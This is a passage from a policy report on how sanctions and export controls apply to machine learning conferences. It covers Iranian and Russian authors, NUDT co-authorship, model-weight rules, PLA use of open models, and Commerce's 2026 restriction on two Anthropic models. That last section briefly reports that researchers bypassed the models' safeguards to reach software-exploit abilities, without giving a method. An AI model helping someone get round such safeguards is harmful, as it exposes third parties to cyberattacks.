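A conference that relies on the permissive reading could be penalised if OFAC disagrees. Violations generally carry strict liability, as IADC's *International Sanctions and Export Controls* notes, so OFAC can impose a civil penalty on an organisation that acted in good faith. The maximum civil penalty under IEEPA is $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Criminal penalties reach $1 million and twenty years in prison, but only for wilful violations. For the Russia programmes, OFAC has up to ten years to act, according to BakerHostetler's *Current State of U.S. Economic Sanctions Imposed in Response to Russia's Invasion* (2024). Refusing a few papers does the foundation little harm, and the excluded authors have no obvious way to challenge the decision.

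The Treasury's recent treatment of expert testimony also gives lawyers a reason for caution. In 2026 Josh Paul, a former State Department official, asked it to confirm that he could testify as an independent expert in a Canadian lawsuit involving a blocked Palestinian organisation. It instead gave him a temporary licence with conditions. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A License to Speak Is a Victory but Durable Protections Are Needed*, written from the side that helped Paul, infers that the Treasury believes it may permit or forbid such testimony as it chooses. If OFAC takes that view of expert opinion, an organiser cannot rule out that it will restrict peer review.

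Out of similar caution, the IEEE also withdrew email addresses, database access and conference discounts from members in embargoed countries while it waited for OFAC's answers. Most of its roughly 1,800 Iranian members left, and the IEEE had not restored the benefits when OFAC cleared its peer review in April 2004.

An organiser can reduce the uncertainty by asking the Treasury. The Middle East Studies Association got an answer two months after its lawyers wrote, and the IEEE got its letter through the same kind of inquiry. But the political exchange foundation waited two and a half years and had to sue. NeurIPS could ask OFAC a general question about peer review and publication for blocked institutions well before a submission deadline, without waiting for an author's case to require an answer.

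### An Iranian author after August 2026

Iran is under a broad embargo, so the rules apply to people who live there even if neither they nor their employers are on the SDN list. OFAC used to relax this with a general licence for conferences. The licence, which FindLaw reproduces in *Importation and exportation of services related to conferences in the United States*, let Americans provide services to residents of Iran who took part in public conferences in the US. It also let American sponsors provide services for open events that Iranians attended in other countries, as long as the events were not tailored to Iran. The licence did not cover the Government of Iran and, unlike the publishing licence, made no exception for universities.

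On 24 August 2026 OFAC suspended it indefinitely, together with four other licences. OFAC's *Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations* (2026) cites Iran's disruption of energy markets, attacks on American partners, rebuilding of its weapons programmes and support for armed groups, but gives no reason specific to science. Another of the suspended licences, *General License G*, had allowed American universities to run student exchanges with Iranian ones, recruit their teachers and offer some online courses to Iranians. Organisations had until 8 September to wind down what they were doing. OFAC's *Suspension of Certain Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations General Licenses* (2026), the agency's list as updated that day, does not include the publishing licence.

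Suppose NeurIPS has accepted a paper by a lecturer at a public university in Tehran for its December 2026 meeting. She lives in Iran, and neither she nor her university is blocked. NeurIPS may review and publish her paper, and an American colleague may help her rewrite it, because the Iran publishing licence covers these activities and treats her as an academic rather than a government employee. If OFAC had also blocked her university under another programme, such as one against weapons proliferation, that licence would probably not be enough.

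Her talk is much harder to arrange. In Sydney or Paris, the American foundation would be providing conference services to a resident of Iran, which the suspended licence used to permit. The foundation would now need a specific licence, which covers only this one case. The University of California's *OFAC Suspends Key Iran-Related Authorizations Affecting Academic Activities* (2026) warns staff that such licences take three to twelve months or longer. The suspension came about fifteen weeks before the conference, so even an immediate application might not have been answered in time.

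The foundation could argue that hosting a speaker is not a service, as OFAC accepted for the Beirut meeting. But that ruling concerned political discussion, and OFAC has been stricter about technical talks. TURBOFAC's *Case No. IA-2016-325474-1* describes a letter in which OFAC told an American university that its staff needed a licence to present civil engineering papers in Iran, even if the papers drew only on published work.

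It may be legally easier for the lecturer to present in Atlanta than in Sydney, because a separate rule, which OFAC has not suspended, lets visitors from Iran do in the United States whatever their visas allow. If the State Department gave her a visa to attend the conference, she could probably present.

She could also send a recorded talk. The publishing licence covers only written work, but a finished video should fall under the Berman exemption. It is less clear that the law would allow a live question session from Tehran. The simplest solution is for a co-author who lives outside Iran to present the paper, because the embargo rules for conferences depend on where a person ordinarily lives. An Iranian citizen settled in Toronto could register and present. If every author lives in Iran, the organisers would have to excuse them from the rule that someone must attend, or the paper could lose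 its place.

The position of a researcher at AIRI is almost the reverse.

| Step | Lecturer at an Iranian university that is not blocked | Researcher at AIRI, a blocked Russian institute |
|---|---|---|
| Peer review | Permitted | Probably permitted, but OFAC has not confirmed it |
| Publishing the finished paper | Permitted | Very probably exempt |
| Joint writing with Americans | Permitted under the publishing licence | Needs a specific licence |
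| Talk in Atlanta | Probably permitted with a suitable visa | Doubtful, because of fees and technical content |
| Talk in Sydney or Paris | Needs a specific licence since 24 August 2026 | Doubtful, for the same reasons |

NeurIPS refuses the AIRI researcher at submission, when the law probably gives it the most discretion. Its eligibility statement mentions only the SDN list, so the lecturer in Tehran could submit a paper, have it accepted and only then learn that the foundation might need a licence to let her present it.

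## When do export controls reach published research?

The Entity List bans nearly all exports to NUDT, the Chinese military university that NeurIPS still admits. The ban does not cover conference papers, because published research is outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) no matter who reads it. The controls do apply to related exchanges, such as unpublished code, hardware and private advice between collaborators.

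### Why NUDT may read the papers

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can require licences only for items and activities "subject to the EAR", the Export Administration Regulations. According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, an exporter has no obligations under the regulations if neither the item nor the activity is subject to them. BIS excludes published information, the results of fundamental research, the content of university catalogue courses and the contents of open patents. Putting a university on the Entity List cannot extend the regulations to this material, because the list is part of the same regulations.

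A paper counts as published once its authors make it available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* lists several ways to do this, including putting the work in an open library, distributing it freely at a conference that the interested public can attend, and posting it on a public website. A preprint therefore counts as published the day it goes online, as do datasets and code in an open repository. Neither the reader's identity nor the work's military value makes any difference, so an algorithm for following vehicles from the air is free of export controls once it is on arXiv.

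Work can also count as published before the public sees it. This applies when authors send a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to "domestic or foreign co-authors, editors, or reviewers", or to the organisers of an open conference, intending to make it public if it is accepted. The provision largely answers the worry that led the IEEE to stop Huawei's staff from reviewing papers in 2019, because a submission that a Huawei engineer reviews already counts as published.

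Commerce has made two exceptions that keep some published files under the EAR. One covers some encryption software and is left over from the disputes over cryptography in the 1990s. The other covers files that a computer-controlled machine tool or 3D printer can use directly to make a firearm. Commerce can evidently keep a class of public files under control by writing a rule, but it has written none for machine learning.

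### Results on their way to publication

Collaborators share unfinished code and early training results before they have a manuscript, and a separate exclusion covers this material. BIS's *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* excludes such technology and software from the EAR if the researchers intend to publish it. Fundamental research means basic or applied research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared widely, and for which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for commercial secrecy or national security. The definition follows a 1985 presidential directive that came out of Cold War arguments about Soviet access to American science.

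BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* explains that research intended for publication qualifies for the exclusion from export controls even if no journal accepts it, so a rejection from NeurIPS does not turn the work into a controlled export.

A project can lose the exclusion by accepting a sponsor's conditions. Berkeley Lab's *Fundamental Research Exclusion* tells staff that they lose it if a sponsor or the government must approve their publications, or if they accept citizenship limits on who may join the team. Oregon State University's *Fundamental Research Exclusion* gives the same warning about keeping foreign nationals off a project to satisfy a sponsor. A professor who promises a company that no Chinese student will work on its project, even as a precaution, can bring the project's results under export control.

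A sponsor's restrictions do not bring a paper back under the EAR once it is public. In a worked answer in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), Commerce considered an author whose Energy Department grant required clearance before publication. It said the paper was still outside the EAR, although the author could face penalties under other laws for publishing without clearance.

### What stays under control

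The research exclusion covers a project's results, but Stony Brook University's *Fundamental Research* warns that it does not automatically apply to equipment, software or proprietary information that researchers receive or use. For example, if a chip company gives a laboratory confidential design data under a non-disclosure agreement, the laboratory can publish what it learns within the terms of the agreement, but it may need a licence to show the design data to a foreign student.

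Results also become subject to the EAR if someone decides to withhold them. If a group trains a model for a paper, publishes the paper and then keeps the training code for a start-up, that decision makes the code subject to the EAR, even though the code itself has not changed.

The controls also apply inside the United States. When someone in the country releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person, the EAR treats this as an export, known as a "deemed export", to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. American citizens and green-card holders are not foreign persons. A release can happen when someone has a conversation, reads a document, or inspects equipment closely enough to learn the technology. Merely running a compiled program is not a release, because the rule covers source code but not object code, the form that a computer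 executes.

Deemed export rules usually place few limits on university machine learning laboratories, because most of their code is either intended for release or absent from Commerce's control list. BIS labels unlisted items "EAR99", and a laboratory can share them with most Chinese citizens without a licence. Sharing them with NUDT does require a licence, because its Entity List entry covers every item subject to the EAR, including EAR99 items.

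Universities often give stricter advice than the regulations require. *Resources for SRAs*, which the University of South Florida provides for its research administrators, says the fundamental research exclusion does not cover research outside the United States or collaboration with listed parties. The EAR's text on fundamental research contains neither limit. But someone who collaborates with a listed university can easily pass on an item the exclusion does not cover, and a compliance office that tells staff to avoid such collaborations does not have to check every file. This advice may well deter more joint work than the law does.

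Section 744.6 of the EAR forbids Americans to support certain activities without a licence, even if they send nothing that is subject to the regulations. These activities include missile programmes, nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programmes, and the work of military intelligence bodies in China and several other countries. Support can include a service that the provider knows will help such a body. Publishing a paper openly does not obviously count as support, but privately advising a PLA reconnaissance unit could, even if the adviser drew only on published work.

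### Arms-related data

The State Department controls weapons technology under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). These also exclude information in the "public domain", which Oregon State University summarizes as information that is already published and generally accessible. This exclusion is narrower than the one in the EAR. It has no clause for manuscripts submitted but not yet published, and free distribution at a conference counts only if the conference is in the United States. The provision for fundamental research covers accredited American universities but not company laboratories.

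The State Department also controls "defense services", which include helping a foreigner design or use a weapon. It has long held that such help can need approval even if it uses only public information. China is under an arms embargo, so the department would refuse approval.

In 2008 a jury convicted John Reece Roth, a retired University of Tennessee professor, of violating these rules. He had given a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student access to technical data from an Air Force project that used plasma to control the flight of drones, and he was sentenced to four years in prison. Roth was working under a weapons contract that restricted the data, and very few NeurIPS authors work under such contracts. A paper on a general vision model is unlikely to involve ITAR, but one on the guidance system of a particular missile very probably would.

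### A target-tracking paper with an author at NUDT

Suppose a professor at an American university and a researcher at NUDT decide to write a paper about tracking vehicles in drone video. The method is general, no sponsor restricts the work, and they plan to post the paper with its code and submit it to NeurIPS. No export rule forbids them to write it together, but whether they need a licence depends on what they share with each other.

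| Step | Licence needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The professor ships advanced AI chips to NUDT | Yes | The exclusions cover information and software, not hardware |
| The co-author logs in to the professor's servers from Changsha | Probably not, with an exception for military intelligence | BIS has not traditionally treated remote use as an export |
| The professor sends the laboratory's private tracking code | Yes | It is unpublished, and NUDT's listing covers every item under the EAR |
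| The professor sends code written for this paper | No | It arises from fundamental research, and the authors will release it |
| They discuss the paper's method by email | No | The same exclusion applies |
| The professor emails unpublished know-how that will stay private | Very likely | It is technology that no exclusion covers |
| They post the preprint and submit the paper | No | It is published, or counts as published |
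| One of them gives the talk in Sydney | No | The conference is open to the interested public |

The professor may run the experiments on controlled chips in the United States, and using those chips does not make the results controlled. Remote use is less settled. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS held that giving someone access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, which BIS issued in November 2026, requires licences for chips going to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China and other countries under US arms embargoes. That requirement does not seem to cover lending one co-author the use of a university server in the United States. But the professor would still need to ask whether the co-author's department does military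 intelligence work, because BIS warned in May 2025 that letting such bodies train models on American chips could count as support.

The laboratory's older, private tracking library is the most likely source of a violation. The code may be ordinary, and colleagues at most universities could receive it without a licence. The professor might send it to NUDT without considering the licence rules, because the new experiments need it. Material released *in order to do* research stays under the EAR even when the research itself is fundamental. The simplest remedy is to post the library publicly before sending it to anyone. The library could also fall under a more specific BIS control. In January 2020, for example, BIS used a temporary category for newly important technology to restrict some software for training neural networks to recognise objects in satellite and aerial images.

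Some emails between coauthors will be hard to classify, but the distinction is between what the authors expect to publish and what they intend to keep to themselves. An explanation of why a loss function failed is part of the research. Instructions for running the tracker on a particular drone's processor, which neither author plans to publish, probably are not. If the drone is a weapon, those instructions could also be a defense service under ITAR. Messages about deadlines, or about ideas too general to help anyone build or operate an item, are not "technology" at all.

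Export controls do not reach the preprint or the talk, but they may reach the conversation afterwards. The professor can answer questions from published work without making an export, while telling an NUDT colleague how the private library handles occlusion (objects passing behind other objects) could release controlled technology. Taking a laptop that holds the private library to Sydney also counts as an export, though licence exceptions commonly cover a traveller's own working tools.

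Enforcement of these distinctions depends almost entirely on the professor. The government normally cannot see the emails, and it can tell little from the published paper about which files its authors exchanged. A licence application would expose the collaboration to officials who presume refusal, so a careful professor would share only public material. Without that care, a professor might never learn of the problem.

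### Model weights

Commerce first tried to control model weights in January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, with the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule created a new entry, 4E091, for the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations, which only the largest training runs of the time approached. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), exporters would have needed a licence for every country, and BIS would have refused applications by default. The rule also covered some models that foreign companies trained on chips made with American technology.

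The AI Diffusion framework's control on model weights applied only to closed models, whose developers keep the weights to themselves, as Akin's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* (2025) notes. Published weights were exempt. BIS also exempted any closed model weaker than the best open one, since an export ban on it would have achieved nothing. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that the exemption for published weights left most open-source development outside the controls. This is true, but removing the exemption would not have been enough on its own, because an export licence controls who receives a file from its owner, and a public download has no particular recipient to license.

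Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule. Two days before the deadline, Commerce announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. A year later, the Government Accountability Office, which advises Congress, concluded that the announcement had only stopped enforcement and that the rule remained legally in effect (GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026)). BIS formally removed it on 19 November 2026, in the same rule that dealt with remote access to chips. Many accounts instead treat the 2025 announcement as the end of the control on weights.

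### Commerce's letter to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 Commerce sent the AI company Anthropic an "is informed" letter, a notice telling one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. According to Just Security, Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. This one required a licence before any foreign person anywhere could have access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two AI models already on the market. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says this included its own foreign employees. The company could not sort its customers by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

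The government was concerned about hacking. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a US company had reported that researchers had bypassed the models' safeguards and gained access to an ability to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic disputed how serious this was, saying the technique had found a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find.

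On 26 June, Commerce let approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports that Commerce lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, later told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the action and that no such review was required (S&P Global, 2026).

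The legal basis was weak. Anthropic's customers never received the weights, only answers to their questions from a model on the company's servers, so Commerce had to treat that exchange as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why this is doubtful. In 2016 BIS wrote that potential access to technology does not amount to releasing it, and it had classed cloud computing as a service outside the EAR. Commerce's best reply is that a rival can recover some of a stronger model's abilities by training its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. But engineers can also reconstruct source code from a compiled program, with difficulty, and BIS still does not treat giving a foreigner the compiled program as a deemed export.

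Congress seems to have shared the doubt. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if Commerce already had that power. The letter also relied on a provision about military intelligence users in a few named countries to justify a requirement that covered every foreigner. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic to the government and finds the framework plausible on its face. He argues that weights are the cleanest target for export controls and that some dangerous outputs might count as technology, but he too finds it far from clear that using a model remotely is an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the restrictions a week later, apparently before any court had ruled on the question.

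The exclusion for published software does not seem to have covered Fable 5. It depends on people being free to obtain the software and pass it on, and customers could question the model but could not get a copy. The Harvard essay suggests that Anthropic could still have invoked the exclusion because so many people were using the models. If Anthropic had instead posted the weights for download, the exclusion would have applied in full, and a later letter could not have recalled the copies.

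A company that keeps its model on its own servers risks a licence requirement, even though it can monitor users and cut them off, while a company that gives the weights to everyone, including NUDT, does not. The government's later policy keeps this difference. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers of the most capable models cooperate with the government before release. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the scheme is voluntary only in name. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, points out that the administration has not published the framework, so outsiders do not know which models it covers. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that it excludes open models.

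Commerce would probably need a new exception, like those for encryption and firearm files, to control published weights, and opponents would challenge it as a restriction on speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but would still build constitutional safeguards into any licensing scheme. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, thinks recent Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government only limited room to regulate open weights.

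### Rules outside the United States

Most other exporters of advanced technology also exclude published work, but many protect unpublished research less generously. Their exemptions derive from the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 states, including Russia but not China, agree on lists of arms and dual-use goods to control. Its General Technology Note exempts technology "in the public domain" and "basic scientific research". Basic scientific research is narrower than the American category of fundamental research because it excludes work directed mainly at a specific practical aim. A target-tracking project would probably not qualify. The researchers could rely on the public-domain exemption once they posted the paper, but not for listed technology in their earlier drafts.

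The European Union's 2021 dual-use regulation copies the note and is directly binding in every member state. It also lets governments require licences for unlisted items with a military end use in countries under an arms embargo. Few machine learning methods are on the control lists, so a European professor working with NUDT would worry more about this end-use rule than about the lists.

The United Kingdom kept similar exemptions after leaving the EU, and in 2022 it extended its own military end-use control to China. It has no general equivalent of the deemed export rule. Instead, the Academic Technology Approval Scheme vets many foreign students and researchers in sensitive subjects before they receive a visa. Once cleared, they can usually work alongside colleagues without further licences.

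In 2024 Australia amended its Defence Trade Controls Act, bringing it closer to the American system. Someone in Australia now generally needs a permit to give listed military or dual-use technology to a foreigner there, unless the foreigner comes from one of about two dozen exempt countries, which do not include China. The amendments also exempt fundamental research, which they define much as American rules do. A NeurIPS speaker in Sydney can therefore present a paper to an audience that includes PLA researchers. An engineer who privately shows them a company's unpublished sonar software could commit an offence under Australian law, whatever American rules apply.

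China also controls technology leaving the country. Since August 2020, when the American government was pressing for a sale of TikTok, China's catalogue of restricted technologies has included some AI methods, among them personalised recommendation and certain speech and text technologies. An Export Control Law followed that December, covering transfers from Chinese citizens and organisations to foreigners as well as shipments abroad. In October 2025 Beijing restricted rare-earth technology but exempted public-domain technology and basic scientific research, in terms much like Wassenaar's. It suspended the order a month later. The NUDT author in the example would therefore have to consider both Chinese export controls and military secrecy rules before sending any code to the professor.

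## How do military-linked laboratories take part in open machine learning?

China's military universities publish at the main machine learning conferences, but there appears to be no public count of how often. Accepted papers list their authors' affiliations, so researchers could compile one for NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR or the computer vision conference CVPR. Published tallies rank countries and the largest institutions, and don't single out the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) or the Seven Sons. Researchers have better data on what the PLA's own scientists publish in Chinese, on joint papers with foreign universities and on who sells AI to the PLA. There are only scattered reports of military use of open models.

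### Papers by NUDT authors

deep-diver's *National University of Defense Technology*, a page in an automated index of conference papers, lists six NeurIPS 2024 papers under the university. Four are general work on methods. One tests whether language models can reason about cause and effect, and another analyses asynchronous training, in which many processors update a model without waiting for each other. The other two improve ways of representing databases of facts as numbers and of sorting incomplete data into groups.

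The remaining two papers are closer to what an army might want. LoD-Loc works out a drone's position and orientation by matching building outlines in its camera image against a simple 3D map. This makes the drone less dependent on satellite navigation, which an enemy can jam, though it would be similarly useful to a delivery company. The other paper uses reinforcement learning to train an agent to reach whichever goal it is given.

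None of the six papers looks likely to violate NeurIPS's ban on research meant mainly to make weapons more lethal. Six is a minimum for one conference in one year, because the index lists only one institution per paper and so probably misses papers on which NUDT authors joined a team led from elsewhere. The Seven Sons almost certainly account for many more papers, because they are large engineering universities with civilian students and staff.

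### What China's security forces published from 2010 to 2019

The fullest study of publishing by Chinese military researchers is several years old. *The Public AI Research Portfolio of China's Security Forces* (Murdick, Chou and colleagues, 2021) covers AI papers from 2010 to 2019 whose authors gave a direct affiliation with the PLA, the national police or the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force. The researchers searched CNKI, the main Chinese database of academic papers, and several worldwide databases. They found 51,602 of the papers, or 93 percent, only in CNKI. The other 3,734 had appeared elsewhere, largely in English-language venues.

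Between 2017 and 2019, the number of AI papers that China's security forces published openly grew by about 18 percent a year, while their papers on all subjects fell by about 3 percent a year. PLA researchers wrote the great majority of these AI papers in CNKI. The largest field of application was computer vision, including target detection, object tracking and the recognition of faces and vehicles. Hospitals and other medical bodies contributed to about 12 percent of the AI papers, so some of the work was unrelated to fighting.

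Murdick and colleagues also grouped the papers into topics based on which papers cited one another. Security force authors had published in English on all but one of the 1,690 AI topics they covered in Chinese. A foreigner who read only the English papers could therefore have learned roughly which subjects the PLA's scientists worked on, but would have missed most of what they wrote on those subjects.

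The study covered only authors who declared a direct affiliation with the security forces, so it left out a Beihang professor's work on a PLA grant unless a co-author came from those forces. This matters because university and military researchers often worked together. Air force authors were most active in research on combining uncertain evidence to recognise targets, and 56 of their 106 papers on that topic had co-authors from the Seven Sons universities. The researchers also thought the security forces probably avoided discussing specific applications in public.

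Chinese research has grown greatly since 2019, so the 93 percent figure may no longer hold. If it still does, barring PLA authors from English-language venues would leave more than nine-tenths of their public AI papers unaffected.

### China's share of the literature

Chinese institutions now write so much of the literature that military universities account for a small part of the Chinese contribution. ICLR received 19,525 valid submissions for its 2026 meeting and accepted 5,355 (ICLR, 2026). Estimates of China's share of the accepted papers range from 28 to 44 percent, mostly because analysts counted differently.

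Dmytro Lopushanskyy, a computer scientist at Seattle Children's Hospital, made the count that spread most widely. He gave every institution a full point for each paper it appeared on, regardless of how many others shared the work. By this method, mainland China had about 44 percent of the total for the top 50 institutions and the United States about 32 percent, as South China Morning Post's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026) reports. Tsinghua University led with 332 papers. When he divided the credit for each paper among all its institutions, the two countries were almost level.

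AI World, a group that maps the AI industry, reports in *Most ICLR papers written in China* (2026) that Chinese institutions led in ordinary papers, which authors present as posters, while American institutions led in orals. Orals made up about 4 percent of accepted papers.

| Method of counting, ICLR 2026 | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Full credit to every institution, top 50 institutions only | About 44% | About 32% |
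| Credit divided among a paper's institutions | 28.1% | 28.3% |
| Affiliations on poster papers | About 40% | About 30% |
| Affiliations on oral papers | About 30% | About 40% |

The divided count best shows how much of the work each country did. Full credit favours institutions that often collaborate, since a paper by four universities yields four points. The top-50 limit also leaves out smaller contributors, which probably explains part of the gap between 44 and 28 percent. The higher figure is more relevant to conference organisers, though, because a rule against an institution affects every paper that lists it.

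NeurIPS shows a similar pattern. In AI World's analysis of the 2025 conference, Praas, Balland and colleagues (2025) found that China had overtaken every other region as the largest contributor. The conference accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submitted papers, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. For NeurIPS, AI World used the affiliations in authors' OpenReview profiles, but it took its ICLR figures from the papers themselves, so the two sets of figures cannot show a trend from one conference to the next. Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview*, which seems to count authors rather than papers, has 12,046 entries for China and 9,058 for the United States.

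China's share of authorship has also grown in journals and proceedings beyond machine learning. Scott Delman of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest professional society in computer science, told The Wire China that 40 percent of the roughly 40,000 articles the ACM published in 2025 had corresponding authors in China. That was twice the share in 2020.

An author at Tsinghua and an officer at NUDT both count as "China" in these figures, so none of the figures measures military participation. They do show how widely a rule would apply if it used nationality as a proxy for military ties.

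### Working with foreign universities

Joint work between the United States and China has fallen as a share of their total output. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications from the past 25 years and found that partnership between the two countries in AI peaked in 2019, The Wire China reports. She sees research networks separating into two clusters, one around each country. The number of joint papers may not have fallen, because China's total output grew so quickly over the same period. But Ren Mengye of New York University said he had seen "very few, if any" collaborations between the two countries, and that colleagues worried about even giving a talk at a Chinese university.

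Zhang's data cover all Chinese institutions. Researchers who try to isolate the military ones must decide which institutions to include. CRSI (2026), an American research-security group, examined papers from January 2019 to July 2025 that US institutions wrote with laboratories that China itself designates as national defence laboratories. This test is clear and avoids guessing at an institution's loyalties. But CRSI concedes that separating these laboratories from others that do defence research "may, in practice, be a semantic exercise", since many Chinese laboratories without the designation run classified programmes or work with the PLA.

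In Britain, joint work with institutions that have military ties has held steady. Strider (2025), a company that sells intelligence on such ties, counted more than 8,000 papers since 2020 that UK-affiliated researchers wrote with research institutions it classes as PLA-linked. The papers averaged over 1,500 a year through 2024 and involved more than 5,000 researchers. They cover all of science and engineering, including hypersonics and jam-resistant communications, and Strider's headline figure does not separate out AI.

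Nearly 400 of the papers, less than 5 percent of the total, had NUDT co-authors. The rest of the total depends on which other institutions Strider counts as linked to the PLA, and the company has a commercial interest in finding many. The NUDT papers are its strongest evidence because nobody disputes that NUDT is a military university. Even 400 papers in about five years, in one country, is a lot of contact with an institution to which the United States bans nearly all exports.

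A joint paper shows that people worked together, but not what they exchanged. Two authors may have shared a laboratory for a year, or one may have corrected the other's English. A list of papers also leaves out collaborations that produced none.

### Who sells AI to the PLA

The PLA's purchases show how many leading research institutions work for it. McFaul and colleagues at Georgetown used keyword searches and language models to identify AI contracts in the PLA's procurement notices for 2023 and 2024. They found 1,560 organisations that had won at least one contract and looked closely at the 338 that had won two or more. Most of those 338 were under no US sanctions.

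All of the Seven Sons won AI contracts, 114 in total. Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an won the most, with 33. Institutes and other affiliates of the Chinese Academy of Sciences won 92. These institutions have worked with the defence industry for decades, so their contracts are not very surprising.

The civilian universities are harder to classify. Shanghai Jiao Tong University won fifteen contracts and Tsinghua seven. One of Tsinghua's was for software that generates virtual targets for drones, which McFaul and colleagues think may help to stress-test the drones' targeting systems. In Lopushanskyy's count, the two universities took the top two places at ICLR 2026. If "military-linked" means having sold AI to the PLA, it covers the largest contributors to open machine learning, but if it means belonging to the armed forces, it covers only NUDT and a few others.

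Existing lists of risky universities are an incomplete guide to which ones do military work. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank in Canberra, keeps a tracker that rates Chinese universities by their defence ties. Of the 51 universities with at least two contracts, the tracker rated 29 as high or very high risk and 14 as medium or low, and it omitted eight. A conference that excluded only the 29 would have admitted the other 22. One of them, East China Normal University, was rated low risk but won five contracts, including one for software that helps unmanned vehicles make sense of their surroundings.

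Contracts were mostly small. They averaged about $161,000 for research institutions and about $747,000 for state-owned companies. The notices that gave a price totaled $535.5 million over two years, a tiny part of China's military spending. But the PLA's buying was growing. It published 1,249 AI notices from May to December 2024, about a fifth more than in the same months of 2023.

The notices leave out classified work, and a batch from early 2023 is missing. The study's definition of AI is also broad enough to include virtual reality and logistics systems. More important for conferences, the notices list institutions but not their staff. Tsinghua's ICLR authors may have no part in the university's contracts and may not know about them. The notices also do not show whether a supplier used open research to do the work, although that would be hard to avoid in machine learning.

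### Military use of open models

In the best-known case, six Chinese researchers, some of them at institutes under the PLA's Academy of Military Science, took a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama, the model family whose weights the American company Meta releases, and trained it further on military dialogue. They called the result ChatBIT and intended it to answer questions and help process intelligence. Their paper dates from June 2024, and Reuters reported on it that November.

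ChatBIT's developers reported that it outperformed some other models that were roughly 90 percent as capable as GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest widely used model, but they did not explain how they defined performance. They trained it on a small set of 100,000 military dialogue records and did not state whether anyone in the PLA was using it. ChatBIT was built on Meta's Llama, whose terms prohibited military use, but the ban had no practical effect once the developers had a copy. Within days of the news report on ChatBIT, Meta opened Llama to US national security agencies and their contractors.

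By 2025 military researchers in China could build on strong Chinese models instead. That October, Reuters reported finding a dozen PLA tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek, whose developer publishes its weights, and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen models. The state arms maker Norinco had already shown a military vehicle that it said ran on DeepSeek and could carry out combat support tasks by itself. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based planning system could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. Reuters could not establish whether all of the products it found had been built.

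These cases show that people working for the PLA adapt open models and try to buy systems based on them. They are poor evidence of how well the systems work, because the claims come from sellers and from researchers describing their own projects, and Chinese suppliers in 2025 had a strong incentive to mention DeepSeek in their marketing. It is therefore harder to tell how much the armed forces gained from open weights.

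The public record also understates the use, because a laboratory can download weights or read a paper without a contract or a co-author. A PLA laboratory that adapted Qwen and published nothing about it would not appear in any of this evidence.

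## How did the United States treat Soviet scientists and open conferences?

American officials in the early 1980s also had little record of what a rival's armed forces took from open research. They believed Soviet visitors were collecting military technology at scientific meetings, and for a few years they tried to keep the visitors out or have papers withdrawn. A National Academies panel then examined the evidence, and its conclusions shaped the policy that still keeps most American university research free of secrecy rules.

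### The conferences of 1980 and 1982

In 1976 a Pentagon task force under J. Fred Bucy, the president of Texas Instruments, argued that export controls should protect design and manufacturing knowledge more than finished products. Congress took up the idea in the Export Administration Act of 1979. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan at the end of that year, the Carter administration began to apply export rules to scientific meetings.

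The restrictions started in February 1980 with a conference on magnetic bubble memory, computer storage that records data as magnetised spots in a thin film. Five days before the meeting, the Commerce Department told the organiser, the American Vacuum Society, that talking to foreign nationals inside the United States could count as exporting technical data. According to Wallerstein (1982), in *The Historical Context of National Security Concerns About Science and Technology*, the society would need an export licence before it admitted scientists from communist countries. Violators risked heavy fines and up to ten years in prison. The society withdrew its invitations to scientists from the Soviet Union, Poland, Hungary and China, and other foreign participants had to sign agreements not to pass on what they learned.

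The government's legal authority came from the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The society later asked the government to exempt talks at any meeting open to the public, whether or not the organisers published proceedings, and today's rules are similar.

That same month the State Department used a different power against a meeting on nuclear fusion, and refused visas to eight Soviet scientists.

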